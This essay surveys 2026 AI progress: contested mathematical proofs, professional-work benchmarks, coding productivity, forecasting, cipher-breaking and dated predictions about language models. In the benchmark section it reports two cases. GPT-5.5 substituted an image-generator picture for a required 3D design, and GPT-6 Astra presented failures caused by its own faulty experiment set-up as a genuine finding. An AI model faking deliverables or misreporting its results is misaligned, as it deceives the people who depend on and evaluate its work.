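The Navier–Stokes announcement began a bitter dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough in August. They proved that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been constructing such breakdowns with rougher forces for several years. In a statement quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after hearing about his and Alpöge's work. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and says he got no answer.

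OpenAI denied all the allegations (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had accessed the two mathematicians' private data, but at first it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Nobody has produced evidence that the drafts trained the model behind the proof, and Buckmaster said he was not accusing anyone.

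The proof's originality depends more on where the forced approach came from than on who published first. Buckmaster thought it suspicious that OpenAI had used a smooth force, because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying this. But the idea could also have come from the official problem, which lists a breakdown with a smooth force as one of the acceptable answers. If the drafts had reached the model after all, its proof would be less original than it looks, but still more than a copy, because the pair's finished results did not cover ordinary viscosity.

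The committee that accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof made a similar complaint. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, says that the company did not properly credit the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Poor citation makes it hard to identify what is new in a proof, though it doesn't mean that the model copied it. Outside mathematicians traced the sources of the unit distance disproof themselves, but doing the same for the Riemann proof would be a far bigger job. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge's timeline even begins with a result that OpenAI had announced.

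Mathematicians have no settled rule for crediting a model. The Leiden Declaration, guidelines that thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* These conventions determine who is responsible for a paper, which may be a different question from who had the ideas.

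András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues that failures of attribution like those alleged already happen in mathematics, though he does not excuse them. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he says that he always thinks twice before discussing his unfinished projects, because a colleague might take an idea. He says this sometimes happens innocently, when someone forgets a conversation and later "rediscovers" an idea from it, and he compares this to a language model with the conversation in its training data.

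### Whether a proof needs a reader

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration against the way companies were using mathematics. Tao (2026) posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They object that companies treat such problems as a benchmark, while for mathematicians a solution is a proxy for the real aim of understanding. The Chinese report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026) explains that solving a famous problem used to usually mean finding a new method or concept, which others would then simplify over many years until students could learn it. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which ideas grow. They also complain that hurried announcements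 leave no time to identify what is new or to cite earlier work.

More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the standards for understanding and proof have always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups is spread over thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb.

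Juhász thinks that the aim of mathematics is to increase public knowledge, not to give researchers a rewarding journey. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure found by AI because they value the slow work of running experiments. He also notes that mathematicians gave their highest honours to people who solved old problems, and that some began to call the problems mere proxies only after AI had become better at solving them. There is some truth in this, but William Thurston, another Fields medallist, had already argued in 1994 that the point of mathematics is to advance human understanding. Juhász's defence also assumes that the model produces a proof people can read and build on, but the Riemann proof, released four weeks later, consisted only of Lean code.

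In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that understanding is part of what makes something a proof. They say a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can follow it themselves. It therefore has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share it. On this view, people who accept the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the code are relying on testimony, even if it is extremely reliable.

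A human attempt that became public on the same day shows that being readable isn't enough. People could read Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis in the ordinary way, but within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it, and Masullo says it is far from ready. De Toffoli and Duede's definition gives a good account of why mathematicians want a proof to be both readable and correct. Whether to call the Lean code a "proof" is then partly a choice of words.

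### Shorter proofs

Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof. The code shrank much faster than that. Volunteers first tried deleting everything that the final theorem did not use. As Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports, this removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions:

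| Version | Lines of code | Files | Time to compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 17.4 million | 175,187 | 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine |
| Readable edition | About 300,000 | 801 | – |
| Compact edition | About 76,000 | 792 | 1–2 hours on a 12-core computer |

Rubinstein checked the compact edition, and six checking programs accepted it. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, compared with 250,000 for the original. This assumes that a line contains the same amount of mathematics in both versions, so a readable account would probably be longer. The original was long partly because it built many tools from scratch. Only 6.6% of it was the final argument, and much of the rest was established theory that nobody had yet formalized in Lean.

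Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler statements, but does not prove any of them outright.

Mathematicians have got further with one of OpenAI's October results, which rules out Landau–Siegel zeros. These would be zeros of functions related to the zeta function, very far from where they should be under the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, was one of several people who had tried for decades to prove they don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians then competed to find the simplest proof. Ben Green of Oxford used conversations with OpenAI's Astra model to work out a version that Tao called "particularly elegant", and Green said he claimed no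 human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, the student who had earlier used GPT-5.2 Pro on an Erdős problem, got the proof down to three pages.

People can come to understand a proof without the proof changing. If a number theorist can teach the Riemann proof to students in 2028, that will not make Claude's contribution in 2026 any more intelligent. No single reader can take in the whole classification of the finite simple groups, yet nobody says that the people who produced it did no intellectual work. Mathematics has not had the full benefit of a proof that no human understands yet, but the lack of understanding is a poor reason to deny that the model reasoned its way to the result.

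The proof's length does weaken the evidence about how the model reasoned. Experts judged the originality of the unit distance disproof by following the argument, and they couldn't do that with 17.4 million lines. There is still some evidence that the proof didn't come from an enormous search with little insight. A blind search would have had no realistic chance of finding even the compact version, and Alpöge could recognise at least some of Claude's ideas as good ones when they came up.

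Explaining a proof is also part of a mathematician's work, and the models did this badly on their own. Alpöge decided not to release the 250,000-page written version because he considered it unreadable. The models seem to explain proofs better when an expert questions them. Bryce Kerr, a mathematician in Australia who produced another of the shorter Landau–Siegel proofs, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and asks more questions when he gets stuck, much as he might with a human author.

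## Professional, scientific and analytical work outside mathematics

A mathematician using Lean can find out within hours whether a proof works, but a lawyer may wait years to learn whether a contract was well drafted, and historians may never agree on whether an interpretation is right. Since reinforcement learning works best where programs can check the answers, Marcus and others doubt that success in mathematics carries over to fields like law and history. Researchers have tested this by giving models tasks that people had been paid to do, and by examining analysis done before the right answer was known.

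### Two tests of paid work

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into 1,320 tasks covering 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work, such as a document or spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

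Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, from October 2025. The experts judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. Two equally good workers would each score somewhat above 50% on this measure, because a tie counts in favour of both.

The grading was imperfect. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and answers from xAI's model Grok occasionally included its name. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they rated it better than the professional's about 23% of the time and unfit for use another 29% of the time. They rated a few of the unfit answers catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses.

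AI systems did much worse on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 240 complete projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

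| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks graded by people | 220 | 240 |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, videos, designs, audio |
| Graders know which work is the model's | No | Yes |
| GPT-5's score | 39% | 1.7% |

The longer projects are probably not the main reason for the difference. In GDPval the models did worse as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall with the time a professional needed. The models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they can finish coding that would take a person hours in minutes.

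The kind of product seems to matter more. Agents delivered 8-second videos instead of 8-minute ones, and drawings of a house whose appearance changed between views. Nearly 18% of their deliverables had corrupted files. Their few successes included written reports, sound effects and interactive charts. GDPval's prompts also specify exactly what to produce and where to find the information. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

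Knowing which work came from the AI may have made the index's evaluators harsher. They agreed with each other 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability when nearly every project fails, because two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree just as often (0.97² + 0.03² = 0.94). These doubts matter less for corrupted files, which evaluators can reject without fine judgement.

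The scores have risen quickly. In the July 2026 update, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Import AI (2026) gave an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that American export controls had interrupted the test. Part of the improvement came from a better set-up, which gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft.

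GPT-5.5 also faked part of a project that called for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Its own 3D design was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave the newest ones success rates two to three times higher than their true rates.

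These results are better evidence about automation than about reasoning. Many of the failures came from trouble with seeing, hearing or operating graphical software, and someone can be a good analyst but very bad at 3D design. Models are also getting better at operating software. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time.

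### Work that is nearly right

Epoch AI's tests are closer to the question, because much of its staff's work is analysis. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the October test covered six models and 11 tasks.

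Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) similarly found that most recent models did well on structured tasks.

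GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. A proof assistant would have rejected a comparable error in mathematics, but no program could detect that Astra had misread its experiment.

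The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in Hong's November test. But Epoch's tests understate progress in one respect, because a test that drops the tasks models have mastered will keep showing failures even as the models improve. The October test left out a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

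Other tests show the same gap between partly correct and finished work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 public tasks modelled on professional work. The leading model there, Gemini 4 Carbon, averages 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. The choice of fields also matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test covers fields where they expect the strongest models to be most useful, such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on it but did badly at software engineering.

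Having to check a model's work also limits how much time it saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if the draft is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

Here w is the chance that the draft is good enough. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, the review took 109 minutes, and the professional would have needed 404 minutes without the model. With w = 0.39, the expected time is 360 minutes, so a model that works 90 times as fast as a person saves only about a tenth of the person's time. With w = 0.71, the expected time would be 231 minutes.

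### More code, fewer extra releases

Programming is a partly verifiable domain, because a program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether the code is clear or worth having. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark intended to measure more than whether tests pass. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and answers are graded on whether the maintainer would accept the change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which covers style and whether the change breaks anything else. Epoch found too little information to judge the benchmark's quality.

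Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a demanding set of tasks, on 27 October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, working alone, had the best result in Anthropic's comparison that November, but scored only 49.1%.

Field data look better, because people review the code before using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. The order gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller requests, so useful output may have grown by less. Reverts also include only the bad changes that somebody noticed. But if the models' code had often broken things, twice as many changes should have caused noticeable problems.

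Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

A bottleneck could explain figures like these. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it with users and fix the problems they find. Suppose writing code was 36% of the work behind a release, and it becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was, which allows only 30% more releases even if the models' code is excellent.

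A less flattering explanation is that some of the extra activity may be rewriting code that was wrong the first time, or adding features that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The missing downloads are consistent with this, but also with users already having enough software. The gap between activity and releases is good evidence that lines of code don't measure useful work, but it reveals little about whether the models reason, since hiring more human programmers could run into the same bottleneck.

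### Forecasts

Forecasting is a better test of original analysis. A forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence about elections, wars or markets, and the outcome can't be in the training data because it hasn't happened yet. No program can check the forecast in advance, but researchers can score it once the outcome is known.

In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The result of a single contest with many entrants depends partly on luck, so a separate comparison with professional forecasters is more informative. Ben Wilson (December 2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical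 tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but about 20 points a year before that.

Metaculus normally compares two forecasters with a logarithmic score:

lead = 100 × ln(p₁/p₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two sides gave to what actually happened. On this scale a lead of 20 points is like giving the outcome 60% when the other side gave it 49%. A lead of 0.26 is like 60% against 59.8%.

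The result counts against the view that the models' abilities stop at mathematics and code, but it doesn't show how the bots reached their numbers. A forecaster can do well by looking up how often similar events happened and adjusting a little. A good probability may also come with a bad explanation. But professional forecasters rely on past frequencies too, and deciding which past events are similar takes judgement.

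### Centuries-old ciphers

In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that most of the list had been solved with AI since mid-September.

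As with open mathematical problems, memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Solutions can also be checked, because a wrong key almost never turns a long message into sensible text. For a cipher that replaces each letter of English with another, about 30 letters of ciphertext are usually enough to rule out every key but one. Solving these ciphers is therefore closer to mathematics than to most historical research.

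They are also a marked advance on GPT-4's performance in 2023, when it often failed to decode a letter-shifting cipher. Its bias towards likely wording caused errors in that test, but such a bias helps in codebreaking, which partly involves guessing what a general would probably write. The risk is that a model supplies plausible words where the text is damaged or the key doesn't fit. Historians can guard against this by checking that the same key works throughout. They still have to establish why a letter matters.

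### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. This was the most disputed scientific result of the autumn. Bacteria use CRISPR systems to recognise and cut the DNA of viruses, and biologists have adapted them to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it does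 not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

If that is right, the Copenhagen team's work partly supports Anthropic's claim, because specialists had independently found the same system and thought it worth pursuing. But it doesn't resolve Mestre's other suspicion, that a person may have supplied the original part of the idea by telling the agents which kind of gene to look for, and near what. The only way to find out is to read the instructions and the agents' records.

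The finding's value is also uncertain in a way that a proof's is not. Researchers can confirm from the databases that the genes exist, but only laboratory work can show what the enzymes do, and in early October nobody yet knew.

### Law, history and philosophy

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to use blind grading by experts to compare model-written legal, historical or philosophical analysis with specialists' work, and several well-known studies measure something else.

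GDPval includes lawyers, but its expert-graded set has only five tasks per occupation, too few to show much about legal analysis. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues report a randomised trial in which law students did six legal tasks with or without AI. Using o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but also introduced some invented material. The trial is good evidence that the model was useful to students, but it did not test the model on its own.

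In philosophy, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American readers rated the model's advice slightly more thoughtful and more correct. These readers were not philosophers, so the study shows that the advice persuaded ordinary readers. A specialist might care more about whether an argument has a hidden flaw or has already appeared in the literature.

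The evidence on the newest models is mainly the impressions of experienced users. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. His trials included reconstructing a notoriously hard humanities course and doing original academic research, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes as interesting and useful. Both knew they were reading a model's work.

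Blind studies would be expensive because experts need time to check the sources and would often disagree. Two good historians can read the same archive and reach different conclusions, so a study would need many graders to separate a weak argument from an unpopular one. These difficulties help explain the shortage of evidence, but confident claims in either direction are still unjustified. In political science, Hall and Myers found the models better at designing studies than at choosing questions, which is a reason to expect uneven results in neighbouring fields too.

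## Dated predictions and what became of them

Since 2022, sceptics and enthusiasts have both made confident claims about language models that turned out to be wrong, sometimes within days. The tables below list six public, dated claims from each side, including some that held up. Each could be tested against later events. The claims are not a random sample, so the number that proved correct is weak evidence about which side judges better.

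Among the sceptics, Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist, Bryan Caplan an economist and Cal Newport a computer scientist who writes about technology.

| Sceptical claim | Test | Outcome by December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022: no model trained only on text will learn that an object moves with the table under it | Ask later models | Wrong | About a year |
| Marcus, March 2022: more scale alone will not fix unreliable reasoning and invented facts | Compare larger models | Partly right | Still disputed |
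| Hofstadter, June 2022: absurd questions expose the lack of any concepts behind GPT-3's answers | Ask later models | ChatGPT recognised the nonsense | About six months |
| Caplan, January 2023: no AI will get As on five of his six latest exams by January 2029 | Caplan grades the answers | Bet still open, but GPT-4 got two As | Three months to the first A |
| Newport, 2024: language models will never plan, however large they are | Planning problems | Wrong | A few months |
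| Marcus, 2024: fields with checkable answers will gain most | Compare mathematics with other fields | Right | Under two years |

The other side includes Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It also includes Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, who ran the AI companies Inflection and Anthropic, respectively, when they made their predictions.

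| Enthusiastic claim | Test | Outcome by December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, June 2022: before 2030 there will be a language model that even Marcus admits is significantly better | Marcus's own statements | Almost certainly right | Four years at most |
| Meta, November 2022: its model Galactica can summarise research and write scientific articles | Public use | Meta withdrew the demo | Three days |
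| Suleyman, June 2023: models will largely stop inventing facts by 2025 | Errors of new models | Wrong | Deadline passed |
| Musk, April 2024: AI will be smarter than the smartest person, probably by the end of 2025 | Broad comparison with people | Wrong | Deadline passed |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: the science test GPQA will fall within one or two generations of models | Compare scores with specialists' | Right | Three months |
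| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within six months | Share of new code | Wrong for the industry as a whole | Deadline passed |

### Questions that later models could answer

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Yann LeCun said he believed that no text in the world explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it. He was probably right that few texts state this, but a network can more easily predict stories about cups on trays and luggage on trains if it has learned that things usually move with whatever they rest on. A correct answer about the table doesn't refute LeCun's wider view that text contains too little information about the physical world. That limitation would matter more for controlling a robot than for writing an essay.

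Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. It replied that the record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, and that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. It also gave a date for the second time that Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought systems that combine language with perception and action might eventually recognise absurd questions. He also guessed that machine consciousness was decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that.

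The failure depended partly on the prompt. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* told GPT-3 to answer "Yo be real" whenever a question was nonsense, and it mostly did. Without that instruction, GPT-3 continued the text as if every question had an answer. So it could tell sense from nonsense to some extent, though a person wouldn't have needed the instruction. ChatGPT reportedly got Hofstadter's examples right, but it still made up many answers to other questions.

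Hofstadter had not expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, but he changed his mind in 2023. He said, in remarks quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, that this "just shows that I'm naive". A commenter there points out that he had missed that each new token goes back into the network as input.

A year later, in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, Newport relied on the same feature of the design, arguing that such networks are static and cannot iterate, so they can't truly plan "no matter how big we push these systems". Within months, o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld problems. It did much worse on the disguised ones, so Newport could still have said that it didn't plan in general. That claim is hard to defend now that a Gemini model has matched the best conventional planners on new tasks.

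### Caplan's exam

ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. In *AI Bet*, Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies deliver less than promised, and he bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not master Caplan's exams by 2029. The bet is a better test than most because Caplan wrote the exams, graded them and had money on the outcome.

Three months after the D, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, wrote that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years. He did not concede, but put his chance of winning at 10–15%. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, had also graded GPT-4's answers to the exam and given them an A, but wasn't yet sure GPT-4 was good enough to win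 the bet.

"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote. The base rate was a reasonable starting point, but it was no reason to disregard later evidence. Suppose language models had a 5% chance of being an exception, and a jump from D to A in three months is 20 times as likely for an exception as for an overhyped product. The jump then raises the odds of an exception from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of about 51%.

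Caplan first thought that his blog post about the exam had got into the training data. He later gave GPT-4 a new exam from autumn 2023, and it got another A, with 74 out of 90 (Caplan, in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*), which memory of the first exam can't explain.

GPT-4 earned its A on the first exam partly by knowing the course reading. It got full marks on two questions, both about what a particular economist had argued in that reading. It did worst, with 3 out of 10, on whether licensing car mechanics would raise their wages, which requires basic supply and demand. A student who had read everything but could not yet apply it would get similar marks.

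### Promises with a deadline

Meta trained Galactica on millions of scientific papers and presented it as a tool for summarising research, solving mathematical problems and writing encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding articles on invented subjects, including the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down after three days. ChatGPT came out two weeks later with the same fault and became very popular, perhaps partly because OpenAI had not offered it as a source of scientific knowledge.

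Suleyman's forecast shows why part of Marcus's 2022 argument has lasted. Its title, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was badly wrong as a forecast of stagnation. But Marcus has since said his main claim was that scale alone would not stop models from inventing facts and reasoning unreliably. Models still invented facts at the end of 2025. The largest gains in reasoning came with reinforcement learning and written steps, not just bigger networks, although GPT-4 had already improved a good deal without those two methods.

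Musk's forecast was also clearly wrong. Two months before the date he considered probable, the best agent failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Amodei's prediction is harder to judge because he did not specify whose code he meant. By September 2025, AI was not writing 90% of the world's code. The following month he said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which is a much narrower claim. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was right that its share would grow, but this has happened more slowly across the industry than he predicted.

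When Aschenbrenner wrote the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of Situational Awareness, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on GPQA, and he expected models to master the test soon. Three months later, o1 scored higher than the specialists OpenAI had recruited to take it. He also expected another jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high school student. That forecast is harder to check, because nobody can measure a later jump on that scale.

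### What the forecasters expected

Forecasters give dates and probabilities, so their errors are measurable. In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of progress on the MATH benchmark from the platform Hypermind. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, close to the forecast for 2025.

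The people who built the benchmark were also pessimistic. According to Situational Awareness, they wrote that simply making models bigger would be impractical and that progress would probably need new algorithms. They may have been right about size. Minerva was very large, but it also trained on extra scientific text, wrote out its steps and chose the most common of many answers. But they wrongly expected such methods to take a long time to find.

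Steinhardt did much better the next time. In July 2022 he published ranges of possible scores for June 2023. The actual result on MATH, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his range, so he had thought a higher score slightly more likely than a lower one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the result was at the 66th percentile. Both results were close to the middle of his ranges.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3%, and experts in AI gave it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups had thought it very unlikely. Skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently didn't transfer well to a field changing this fast.

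The error on the Riemann hypothesis was larger still. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement on 20 November. Many forecasters don't update their entries, so he thinks they really expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but nowhere near as early as 2026. Claude did no better when asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, giving 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

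In August, after Anthropic announced a result on a related question about prime numbers, Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been a fair description of the result, but it was a poor indication of what would happen over the next three months.

Forecasters can also overreact. Within a week of the Riemann proof, betting-market odds that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the new odds were too high.

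In 2022 Barnett, who later bet against Caplan, and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would not reach certain milestones by 2026. One of them later explained, in a comment copied on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that his mistake was not noticing that they would lose if past trends merely continued. Extending a measured trend to a specific test, as Aschenbrenner did with GPQA, has worked better than judging what a machine could possibly do. It works much less well when the end point is a goal such as "smarter than the smartest human", because there is no measured trend toward that.

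### Why so many claims aged badly

Many of the claims generalized from one model to all language models. In June 2025, Marcus used Apple's puzzle results to argue that even the newest reasoning models fail to reason reliably beyond their training distribution, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. A month later, two language models reached gold-medal level on new Olympiad problems. His claim could still hold because he wrote "reliably", and the same models could still have failed at long puzzles. But the article's title referred to language models in general, and the study had tested only a few.

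People also react to different parts of the same evidence. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls an email debate in which Hofstadter, Marcus and other critics were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities, and either group could cite many genuine examples.

Another problem with a list of blunders is that critics choose the items because the current model failed them. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right in 70% of attempts. A critic asks each question once and publishes the 30 or so failures. If the critic asks the same, unchanged model those 30 questions again, it will get about 21 right. Real errors are less random than this, but such a list will still exaggerate both the model's original weakness and its later improvement.

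Alexander tried one of Marcus's lists of questions on a five-year-old. According to *Gary Marcus*, a wiki page that quotes Alexander, she got 73% and GPT-3 got 63%. Alexander also noted that later models no longer had most of the flaws Marcus had listed. The child's score is a good reason not to treat such questions as a test of whether a mind can model the world at all. It doesn't show that GPT-3 could model the world, since she and GPT-3 may have failed for different reasons.

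Publishing a failure also gives developers something to train on. Asking the original question again can't show whether they fixed the underlying weakness or only the published example, which is why Caplan's second exam was useful. Training on published failures is easiest where a program can check the answers. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and they have. A sceptic's precise, automatically graded test is therefore also a good training exercise, so the clearest sceptical predictions tend to fail first.

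Enthusiasts more often made the opposite mistake and assumed that a model with a good score had the ability named in the test's title. OpenAI's bar exam result is the best-known case. OpenAI made a related error in October 2025, when it announced already published solutions to Erdős problems as new ones.

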